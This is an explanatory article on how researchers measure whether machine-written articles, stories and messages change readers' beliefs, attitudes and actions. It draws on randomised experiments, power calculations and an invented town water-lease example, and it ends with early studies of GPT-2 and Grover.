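# Measuring the persuasive capacity of long-form machine-generated text

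## What does it mean for a text to persuade or mislead?

Machine-written persuasion is the use of text composed by a computer program to influence what people believe, favour or do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to cover experiments up to October 2025, traces the study of it to the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and reviews work on politics, public health, marketing, misinformation and charity. Part of that work concerns long-form text, which is a self-contained article, story, script or book that its writer expects people to read through. Such a text is static, meaning that its words stay the same whatever the reader does, whereas a chatbot's replies change with what the person types.

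Language models are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write new text in response to an instruction. Given the words so far, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The tap water in our town is", it might draw "safe" in one run and "making" in the next, and the rest of the article will depend on that word. One instruction can therefore produce many different texts, and small changes to the instruction (a warmer tone, a doctor as narrator, more statistics) produce many more. An experiment tests only particular texts, written by a particular model from a particular instruction, so a weak result may come from a clumsy instruction or an unlucky draw.

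### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

In an invented case, the town of Eastbrook owns its waterworks, and its council will soon vote on leasing them to a private company. A campaign group has a language model write a 300-word article against the lease and publishes it on a local news site. The article contains three factual claims: inspectors found lead above the legal limit in three of the forty homes they tested; the lease does not require the company to replace old pipes; and water bills in nearby Millford rose by 30% in the four years after its council signed a similar lease.

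A resident who reads the text may come to believe that some homes have too much lead. A belief is something a person takes to be true and that evidence could show to be right or wrong. She may also turn against the lease, or think less of the mayor who proposed it. These are attitudes, which are leanings for or against a policy, a person or a thing. Her behaviour may change too, if she signs a petition, speaks at the council meeting or starts buying bottled water.

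The three often don't change together. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera Rodríguez, Guriev and colleagues showed groups drawn from 2,480 voters misleading statements about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same subject, or both (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*). The fact-checks improved voters' knowledge but did not change their policy conclusions or their support for Le Pen. Coppock et al. (2023), summing up earlier research, describe the effect of fact-checks on attitudes to the politician concerned as "minuscule at best". One likely reason is that strong attitudes are tied to a person's values and identity, so they can outlast the beliefs that seemed to support them. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) takes this explanation from the psychology of persuasion. An Eastbrook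 resident who dislikes private water companies on principle can learn that the Millford figure is wrong and still oppose the lease.

A change in attitude should not be read as a forecast of what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions in conversations of about seven minutes. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between support and signing was 0.05 across fifteen versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. Instructing the model to focus on information about the issue worked best on attitudes and worst on signing. A modest link could have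 gone undetected, because there were so few versions to compare and signing rates differed little among the eight.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similar result for static text. In the trial, American parents read machine-written letters about climate change, presented as coming from the future. The letters raised empathic concern, but there was no consistent evidence that the parents then behaved differently.

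### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most of this research uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean communication that influences what a person believes, favours or does, whether or not the method is fair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used a chatbot, divides persuasion by how it works, following a scheme from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes someone to hold a false belief.

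This leads to a distinction between two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the method, and on this account manipulation always involves it, because the manipulator fails to respect the other person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change goes against the person's own interests. Suppose the Eastbrook article ends by saying that any parent who stays home on the night of the vote has chosen the company over their child. A father who rolls his eyes at this suffers only process harm, while a mother who feels so guilty that she gives the campaign her rent money suffers both kinds.

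Outcome harm can also follow a fair process. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In Eastbrook, a household might read accurate lead results and switch to an old garden well that nobody has tested. The distinction also matters in law. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is a test of outcomes.

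Deciding whether a passage manipulates is harder than the definitions suggest, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with familiar cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips don't count, since the target usually notices them. If it has to be trickery, nagging and peer pressure are excluded. If any non-rational influence will do, graphic warnings about smoking are manipulative, which few people would accept. A vivid paragraph about a child with lead poisoning could be a fair warning or a scare tactic, and much depends on whether the fear it arouses fits the actual risk in Eastbrook. Real texts also mix methods. The fitness coach in El-Sayed and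 colleagues, for example, cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. A researcher can therefore measure a change of belief from people's answers, but has to judge manipulation passage by passage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses the traditional definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers therefore use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. "Mislead" is often the safer word for machine-written text, because a language model can invent a measurement of lead levels that nobody asked for, and the reader ends up just as wrong as if someone had planned it. A campaigner who publishes that measurement without caring whether it is true does not deceive under the traditional definition, because he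 doesn't believe it is false. He does deceive under a revised version by the philosopher Thomas Carson, which requires only that he intentionally cause a false belief that he does not himself believe to be true.

Under these definitions, the Eastbrook article can persuade readers, mislead them or state falsehoods without doing either of the other two.

The article persuades without misleading if its three claims are accurate, it omits nothing that would change their meaning, and those claims turn residents against the lease.

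The Millford article misleads without a false sentence if, say, bills rose by 32% over the same four years in towns that kept their own waterworks. A fact-checker would find no errors, but readers would still think that the lease drove up the bills. Philosophers call a true statement used to deceive a palter. Choosing which true information to present can be enough to manipulate people, a worry that philosophers also raise about advertising and food labels.

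A text can also be false without persuading anyone. Suppose the model adds that the company has poisoned four reservoirs abroad, and residents find this absurd. If the campaigner knew the claim was untrue and meant residents to believe it, he lied, even though nobody believed it. But he did not deceive them, because deceiving people requires that they come to believe something false. Probably more often, the readers who do believe such a story were already against the lease, so it does not persuade them to oppose it.

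A novelist who invents a poisoned town can mislead readers without lying, since she doesn't intend them to take her sentences as true. If the children in her novel die within a week of drinking water with Eastbrook's level of lead, some readers may finish the book with a false belief about lead. Checking each sentence wouldn't detect this, and the only way to find out is to ask readers what they now think.

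### From a post to a book

Researchers use "article" loosely, and many of the articles in their experiments have fewer than 400 words. The lengths below are approximate.

| Form | Length | What the Eastbrook campaign could fit in |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Under 50 words | The lead finding and a demand |
| Message | 200 words | One claim with two or three reasons |
| Short article | 300 words | Lead, pipes and bills, with a line about the vote |
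| Op-ed | 1,000 words | A connected argument, with replies to objections |
| Short story | Several thousand words | A family that discovers why its youngest is ill |
| Book | Tens of thousands of words | The history of the waterworks, or a novel about the town |

Most experiments fall in the second and third rows. Noels and colleagues found that one-way, static messages dominate the research, largely because they are easy to test. Some of these messages are even shorter, such as the single paragraphs that 7,996 people read in the persuasion experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Conversations also vary widely in length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), elite debaters typed messages averaging about 51 words, roughly the length of a social media post. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model argued with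 people about conspiracy theories they believed. It wrote about 1,226 words over three turns, including an opening message that averaged 445, so a person in that chat read more machine-written prose than most participants in experiments on "articles".

Most obviously, a writer can use the extra length to build a case in which each step rests on the one before. In a post, a writer can assert that the lease is dangerous, but an op-ed leaves room to argue from the lead results to the old pipes, and from the pipes to the gap in the contract, and then to answer the neighbour who says the town can't afford repairs anyway. In a story, the writer can set a scene and develop characters, so that readers see the dispute through someone they have come to care about. Psychologists call this absorption in a story narrative transportation.

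Length also makes a false claim harder to catch than it would be in a post with only one claim. If an op-ed contains twenty checkable claims and one is false, a reader who checks four at random has an 80% chance of missing it, and will probably trust the rest more after finding four sound ones.

A long text makes these things possible, but none of them guarantees a larger effect. Readers may give up halfway, and a longer text has more room for contradictions. Extra words also don't always add substance. In *Just the Facts*, when the model was told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, its output fell by about half, to 588 words per conversation, but it still made about 18 factual claims, compared with 26 before.

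### Coherent, human, credible, persuasive

People who call a machine-written article "convincing" may mean that it is coherent, that they thought a person wrote it, that they trust its content, or that it changed their mind. Researchers measure all four, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Coherence is the closest thing to a precondition for persuasion. Noels and colleagues describe a comparison of 24 language models on short static messages in which a basic score, for whether the model had produced a coherent argument on the right topic and the right side, largely accounted for the persuasiveness of the larger models. Once a model could do this, further size added little. An incoherent Eastbrook article would presumably fail to persuade, but coherence alone only makes an article readable.

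Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the other three separately in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a machine-written message in favour of one of four public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Most participants who were given a label believed it (94.6% of those with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human one). The groups therefore differed sharply in who they thought the author was, but not significantly in how accurate they judged the message to be or in how much their support for the policy changed. The average change was 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment could have missed a small difference between the groups. Few people had firm views on the policies, and the messages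 relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may depend less on who is speaking than a personal story would.

People can also trust an author less without becoming less willing to act on its advice. In a study that Noels and colleagues cite, people who learned that a machine had written some advice rated its author as less competent but were as willing to follow the advice as before.

The easiest mistake is to treat readers' ratings of a text's persuasiveness as a measure of its effect on their opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) tested an interactive model rather than an article. People rated the version that argued for what they already thought as more persuasive, but the ratings differed substantially from how far their opinions actually moved. Similarly, many opponents of the Eastbrook lease would call the campaign's article compelling,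 even though they already agreed with it.

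## How is a text's effect on its readers measured?

A resident who reads the Eastbrook article and then opposes the lease may have opposed it all along. Researchers can't observe what the same resident would have thought without reading it. In a randomised experiment, they instead choose at random who reads the article and compare the groups' later answers. If the groups are large, they will be much alike in age, politics and dislike of private water companies, so a clear difference in their answers must come from what they read. Comparing people who found the article on their own with people who didn't would mostly show that campaign articles attract readers who already agree with them.

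### Building the experiment

The researcher starts with a claim that many readers don't already agree with, such as "Eastbrook should not lease its waterworks to a private company". If 95% of residents already agree, even a superb article can raise agreement by at most five percentage points. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose ten American policy positions on which the average views of Democrats and Republicans were moderate enough to avoid this ceiling.

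In that experiment, 24 language models each wrote three messages of about 200 words for every position, from three slightly different instructions, for 720 messages in total. The researchers kept the bad messages, including some incoherent text from the smallest models. If they had removed these by hand, they would have measured how persuasive a model and an editor are together.

Software then randomly assigned each of the 25,982 participants to a group. About 75% read a machine-written message, 5% read a human-written one and 20% read nothing. Everyone answered four questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100. A message from a model of average size moved support by 5.77 points on average. The researchers asked who had probably written the message only after these questions, so that thoughts about the author would not affect the answers.

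The form of the outcome question affects which changes an experiment can detect. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans set a slider between 0% and 100% before and after reading a short machine-written answer. The slider could not be left at 50%, so everyone had to lean one way. The researchers distinguished a switch, in which the person crosses the middle, from a shift, which is any movement along the scale. A yes-or-no question records only switches, so it would miss a large shift from 80% to 60% but record a small one from 52% to 48%.

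The calculation itself is short. Suppose 960 residents read nothing and 30% of them agree with the claim, while 36% of another 960 agree after reading the machine-written article. The persuasive effect is 36 − 30 = 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. Here it comes to 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, so the article very probably did something, but the experiment can't tell a modest effect from a large one. The 6 points are also an average. Perhaps ten residents in a hundred turned against the lease and four turned in favour of it.

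### What to compare the text with

A group that reads nothing shows what people would think if the campaign never published the article. This is often what the campaign needs to know, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the article changed readers' opinions. Any mention of lead in the tap water might have had the same effect. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the argument, because one has spent time reading and may be tired or bored.

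Giving the comparison group an unrelated text of the same length evens out the time and effort between groups. In their petition experiments, which used conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had the comparison group chat with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Fluoride is a suitable topic when the petition concerns nuclear weapons, but in Eastbrook it would make people think about their water, so an article about library opening hours would be better.

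Comparing a machine-written article with a human-written one shows which is more persuasive. It does not show whether either one works, because two ineffective articles would get the same result, so a good experiment also includes a group that reads no text. The result also depends on which human-written text is used. The ten human messages in the 2024 experiment had already proved persuasive in an earlier study, whereas nobody had selected the machine-written ones. Matching those human messages is harder than matching what an average person would write.

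### How many readers are enough?

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher can work out how many readers the experiment needs. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect, and they aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is as large as they suppose. For two percentages, the number of readers in each group is then roughly

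n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2304) / 0.0036, or about 960 readers per group.

To find out whether a human-written article that brings agreement to 38% is really better than the machine-written one, which brings it to 36%, the campaign would need about 9,130 readers per group by the same formula. The difference is a third as large, and because the formula squares it, the experiment needs more than nine times as many people. An experiment big enough to show that an article works is therefore usually far too small to rank it against another good article.

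With only 960 readers per group, a result of 36% for the machine's article and 38% for the human's would not be significant. This would not show that the machine had matched the human writer, though a press release might say so, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points in the human's favour to 2.3 points in the machine's. The human article could be twice as effective, and an experiment of this size would probably not detect the difference.

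To show that two texts are about equally persuasive, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, she decides how large a difference would matter, say 3 points. She then runs two tests, one to rule out that the machine's article is at least 3 points worse and one to rule out that it is at least 3 points better. If both succeed at the 5% level, the articles are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. In the example the interval runs from −5.6 to 1.6, so the result establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. If the articles really were equally good, about 4,440 readers per group would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The researcher also needs to justify the margin, because a 3-point difference that is negligible in some settings could change the outcome of a close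 vote.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons of models with humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .530), and concluded that models can match human performance, though their methods include no equivalence test. The difference and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, so the average gap is probably small. But results varied widely between studies, so models may do clearly better than humans in some settings and clearly worse in others. All the static texts in the analysis had fewer than 500 words.

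### Why one article is not enough

Testing a single article is fine for a campaign that wants to know whether to print it, but it is a poor basis for a statement about what the model can do. The error of a condition's average has two parts:

error = √(variance between texts / number of texts + variance between readers / number of readers)

Suppose the texts' true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and readers' answers to any one text have a standard deviation of 30 points. Squaring these gives variances of 16 and 900.

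| Texts | Readers in the condition | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

With three texts, an error of 4/√3, or about 2.3 points, remains no matter how many readers take part. Spreading the same 1,000 readers over 30 texts halves the error and requires no extra recruitment.

A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic. In the 720-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated it at 3.42 points between messages, with a further 2.32 points between political issues. If two writers were equally persuasive on average and their messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, one message drawn from each would differ by five points or more about three times in ten, even without any error from the choice of readers. Some of the spread may come from small models whose writing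 was inconsistent, so a strong model's texts may vary less.

The same problem affects advice on how to write. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer can make about a message. The typical advantage of the better option was small, a correlation of about 0.10, and that option could plausibly make a new message either more or less persuasive. So if one story about a sick child persuades readers in Eastbrook more than one page of statistics does, that is weak evidence, even with a million readers, that stories are generally more persuasive than statistics.

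### Asking once or asking twice

So far the residents have answered only after reading, but a resident who scores 90 then may also have scored 90 before. A researcher can ask them beforehand as well and use the first answer to explain part of the second. If the two answers correlate at r, adjusting for the first leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance, and the sample needed shrinks in proportion. At a correlation of 0.8 this fraction is 0.36, so an experiment that needed 960 readers per group now needs about 350. Subtracting the first answer from the second leaves slightly more of the variance, 2(1 − r), or 40%. At a correlation of 0.5, adjustment still reduces the sample by a quarter, but subtraction doesn't reduce it at all.

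The first question may change how people respond to the text by drawing their attention to the topic or showing them what the researcher is testing. People may also stay near their first answer to look consistent, which McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call the "opinion anchor" hypothesis. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results with much more precision. Their article persuaded many political scientists to ask twice.

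In a larger test, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six classic experiments on three samples, with 13,163 Americans in all, and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*). Asking twice did make the effects slightly but consistently smaller. They still recommend it in most cases. Even if anchoring shrank a 6-point effect by a tenth, asking twice would require only about 44% of the sample needed when asking once, up from 36%. Their treatments were brief, such as a fact about foreign aid or a change in a question's wording, so anchoring could be stronger or weaker after a full article. The gain also depends on the extra questions not driving participants away (*Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*).

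Some researchers give every participant both conditions in random order. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive what this design estimates. In the first round, each participant has seen only one condition, so comparing the two groups estimates the true effect, τ. In the second round, the first condition still influences participants. If this carryover differs between the two orders by δ, the second comparison estimates τ + δ, and the average of both rounds estimates τ + δ/2.

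For a persuasive article, δ is unlikely to be zero, because people can't unread it. Suppose the article raises opposition to the lease by 6 points and the effect lasts through the session. Residents who read it first are still 6 points higher when they answer again after the piece on library hours. Residents who read it second have also risen by 6 points by then. The second round shows no difference between the groups, so the average of the two rounds is 3 points, half the true effect. Researchers also can't rely on the usual statistical check for carryover, which failed to detect an artificial carryover effect that Liu and Zhang added to real data. Most experiments on machine-written persuasion avoid the problem by giving each participant only one condition.

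### What can go wrong

Readers who guess the study's purpose may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or the opposite if they resent it. Asking about the lease among several other local matters makes the purpose harder to guess. The risk of distortion is greatest when the comparison group reads nothing, because then only the article's readers have a clue to the purpose. When both groups read an article against the lease, they get much the same clue, so most of the distortion should cancel out.

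Many participants also don't read the text properly. If an article moves those who read it by 6 points but 30% of the group skip it, the measured effect is 4.2 points, and the experiment needs about twice as many people to detect it as it would if everyone read the article. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated 12 older survey experiments in the spring and summer of 2020 and found effects in the same direction but somewhat smaller, possibly because more people taking online surveys were inattentive. Removing everyone who spent only ten seconds on the page would make the groups less comparable, because the no-text group had no page to skim and its hurried members would stay in. Attention checks should therefore come before random assignment, so that they apply equally to all groups.

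Such a check can't guarantee that people will still be paying attention ten minutes later. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports five surveys of 15,159 people in which placing an item early or late made little difference, but reading a 5,000-word story is a different task from answering a long questionnaire. At 240 words a minute, the story takes about 21 minutes and a 300-word article just over one. At £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the petition experiments, 960 readers would cost about £4,000 for the story and £240 for the article. The difference in cost probably explains much of the preference for short texts.

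Long texts also give people more time to quit, which can make a text appear persuasive when it isn't. Say 1,000 residents get a long story and 1,000 get no text, and 300 in each group agree with the campaign. The story changes nobody's mind, but 200 of the residents who disagree find it irritating and close the survey. Agreement among those who remain is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%, so the story appears to have raised agreement by 7.5 percentage points from 30%. In the 2024 experiment, only 0.52% of participants dropped out after the attention check. The rate reached 2.17% for the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent, but this was only eight people. Researchers working with longer texts should report dropout separately for each condition, because a low overall rate can hide differences between conditions.

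A less obvious problem is the wording of the claim that readers judge. An article rarely contains one sentence that sums up its case, so the researcher writes a summary and asks people whether they agree with it. If the summary is stronger than the article, a reader can accept everything in the article and still disagree with the summary. When model and human texts are compared, the summary can also favour one of them. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on propaganda, in which the model's instruction included a concise statement of the thesis. A model that has seen such a statement may well repeat its wording, which a human author who wrote months earlier for other purposes could not have done. One remedy is to ask several questions and have someone who hasn't seen the instruction write them.

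Finally, if a campaign tests ten articles and reports the score of the best one, that score tends to be too high. Suppose all ten would really bring agreement to 36%, and 200 people read each. Chance alone would spread the results with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the highest would on average be around 41%, about 5 points too high. The winning article's apparent advantage over the others would then vanish when a newspaper printed it. To avoid this, the campaign can choose the article with one group of readers and measure its effect with a new group. Many researchers also preregister their experiments, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they can't pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

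### Why not just ask readers how persuasive the text is?

Asking people to rate a text's persuasiveness requires no comparison group and far fewer readers than measuring its effects. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), people rated machine-written posts asking for donations as more persuasive than human-written ones, by 5.09 to 4.84. Whether such a gap means more money for the charity depends on how well ratings predict effects, which health communication researchers have debated for years.

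The case for ratings rests largely on correlations across individuals. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, objects that this is the wrong kind of correlation for choosing between messages. In an invented example of the problem, two articles argue against the Eastbrook lease, and half the readers of each already opposed it.

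| Article and readers | Average rating (1 to 7) | Opposition after reading (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A, already against the lease | 7 | 80 |
| A, everyone else | 5 | 20 |
| B, already against the lease | 6 | 85 |
| B, everyone else | 4 | 25 |

Across the four groups, higher ratings go with stronger opposition to the lease, with a correlation of about 0.85, but this correlation reflects what readers already thought of the lease. Article B leaves its readers more opposed than article A does (55 against 50), even though article A has the higher average rating (6 against 5). A campaign that relied on the ratings would therefore print the less persuasive article.

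In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks by rating and by effectiveness was about −0.05.

Not everyone accepts this. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study that itself relied on ratings, cites newer evidence from a three-week randomised trial with 1,514 adolescents. In that trial, reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024), anti-vaping advertisements that seemed more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping later. Ratings may well be useful for some kinds of message, but one campaign aimed at teenagers is weak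 evidence for using them to rank political articles, or to compare machine-written texts with human ones, where a small difference in polish could raise the rating without changing opinions. The pooled analysis by Hölbling and colleagues includes two comparisons that rest on ratings alone.

People's other impressions of a persuader are no more reliable as a measure of its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it or felt that it understood them, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

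### Actions, and opinions a month later

Researchers can measure a text's effect on behaviour by giving participants something real to do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, participants who said they were willing to sign went to a separate website, and were counted only if they entered their name and email address and pressed a button. In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised the average donation from participants' bonus pay by 8 pence, and led them to make 2.3 more clicks in a dull task, of up to 100 clicks, that earned money for the cause. A researcher who had measured only the clicks would have judged the model much less persuasive.

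Actions are often rare, so studying them takes many readers. If 2% of Eastbrook residents would write to the council without reading the article and the article raises this to 3%, the sample-size formula gives about 3,820 readers per group. Researchers would save a lot of money if they could measure attitudes instead, but the evidence conflicts on whether attitudes can substitute for actions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), also by O'Keefe, compared results within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour, whereas the petition experiments found no such similarity.

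Both findings may be right. O'Keefe's studies compared 22 ways of varying a message, mostly in research that predates language models, while the petition experiments compared a few chatbot strategies that all raised signing by similar amounts. In the petition experiments, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. An article in Eastbrook might likewise fill the council chamber without changing anyone's mind, and a survey of attitudes would then show no effect.

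Most experiments also end minutes after the reading. To find out whether an effect lasts, the researcher has to contact both groups again, because opinion in the comparison group may have changed too, for instance after the council publishes its own water tests. Noels and colleagues found few studies that did this. Those they describe on political attitudes and conspiracy beliefs used conversations with a chatbot and contacted participants again ten days to two months later. Follow-ups are rare partly because of the cost of recruiting enough people. If half of a 6-point effect has faded after a month, the researcher needs about 3,760 people per group to detect the remaining rise from 30% to 33%. If only 60% of participants come back, she has to start with almost 6,300 per group.

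## What did the first tests of machine-written articles show?

The first researchers to show machine-written articles to readers, in 2019 and 2020, asked whether readers found the articles credible and could tell that a machine had written them. They rarely measured whether the articles persuaded anyone. Before then there was little to test. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), the earliest documented story-writing program, SAGA II, dates from 1960 and made short Western plays by choosing at random among branches that its programmers had written in advance. It could not have written a news article on a subject of the user's choice.

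### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable. In other attempts the model repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason or described fires burning under water.

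OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released the second in May, the third in August and the full model nine months after the announcement. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delays gave the company time to look for misuse of each version before releasing the next. They found people discussing misuse in online forums but little sign that anyone was acting on it, though they acknowledged that they could not observe governments or skilled criminal groups. The delay could not have lasted much longer, because students had already reproduced the model from OpenAI's description. Anyone can now use far stronger models, and Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) list several influence campaigns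 that have used generative AI, including a Russian network of fake accounts, in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

### Why the early models lost the thread

A language model can use only a limited amount of preceding text, called its context window. GPT-2's held 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly 750 words. If the Eastbrook campaign had used GPT-2 to write a 1,000-word op-ed, the sentence about lead in three of forty homes would have dropped out of the window before the model finished. The model could then have written that all forty homes were contaminated, or that inspectors had found nothing.

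Texts often went wrong well before that point. During training, a model always predicts the next word of a text that someone else wrote, but when it writes an article it has to continue its own words, including any bad choices. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that text sampled at random from a model became less like the text it had learned from as the sample grew longer. Suppose each word has a 0.1% chance of making an article go wrong. Then 82% of 200-word articles would have no such error, compared with 37% of 1,000-word articles and fewer than 1% of 5,000-word articles. Real models sometimes recover from a mistake, so the actual decline is less steep.

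Zellers and colleagues reduced the problem with nucleus sampling. At each step, the software adds up the probabilities of the most likely words until they reach a set share, such as 96%, and never draws from the rest. This rules out most absurd choices but doesn't plan where the article is heading, and training doesn't directly supply a plan either. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers noted that the training objective weights every token equally, so a wrong preposition counts as much as the wrong owner of the waterworks.

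### Rewriting propaganda

Zellers and colleagues also built a model the size of GPT-2, called Grover, and trained it on articles from 5,000 news sites. Given a website, a date and a headline, Grover writes the article. The researchers gave it these details from propaganda sites and from reputable news sites, then had crowdworkers rate the results alongside the human-written originals. Three crowdworkers rated each article, and there were 100 articles of each of the four kinds. Grover was trained on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, so its articles were probably no longer than about 800 words.

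On a scale from 1 to 3, raters gave Grover's versions of propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.42, compared with 2.19 for the human originals. But for reputable news, they rated Grover's articles below the journalists'.

Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which the researchers say is mostly a matter of style. A model trained on mainstream news would probably write more soberly than a propaganda site does. It may also have toned down the message. Raters found Grover's propaganda slightly less consistent with its headlines than the originals were (2.64 against 2.85 out of 3), and an article that strays from a false headline could seem more trustworthy for that reason alone. Later results have been mixed. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Bashardoust and colleagues in which readers judged machine-written fake news to be less accurate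 than human-written fake news.

### GPT-2 against the *New York Times*

OpenAI gave Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain early access to GPT-2 to test on readers. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. In an early round, they picked the few most readable of about twenty outputs from each version of the model. Readers considered the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. Because the researchers had discarded most of the outputs, these results show how credible GPT-2's stories were after human selection.

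A second round used software instead of an editor to clean up 300 stories from each of the three models. For each model, 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers converted each reader's total to a score from 1 to 10. Solaiman and colleagues reported in 2019 that the average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. An average of 6.91 corresponds to about 3 out of 4 on each question.

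The larger models' advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Kreps and McCain tested the versions one after another instead of randomly assigning readers to them, so the groups may have differed. Williams and colleagues also give the smallest model's score in the later journal article as 6.65, which leaves very little difference between the sizes. Every story started from the same opening sentence, so the results may not extend to other subjects.

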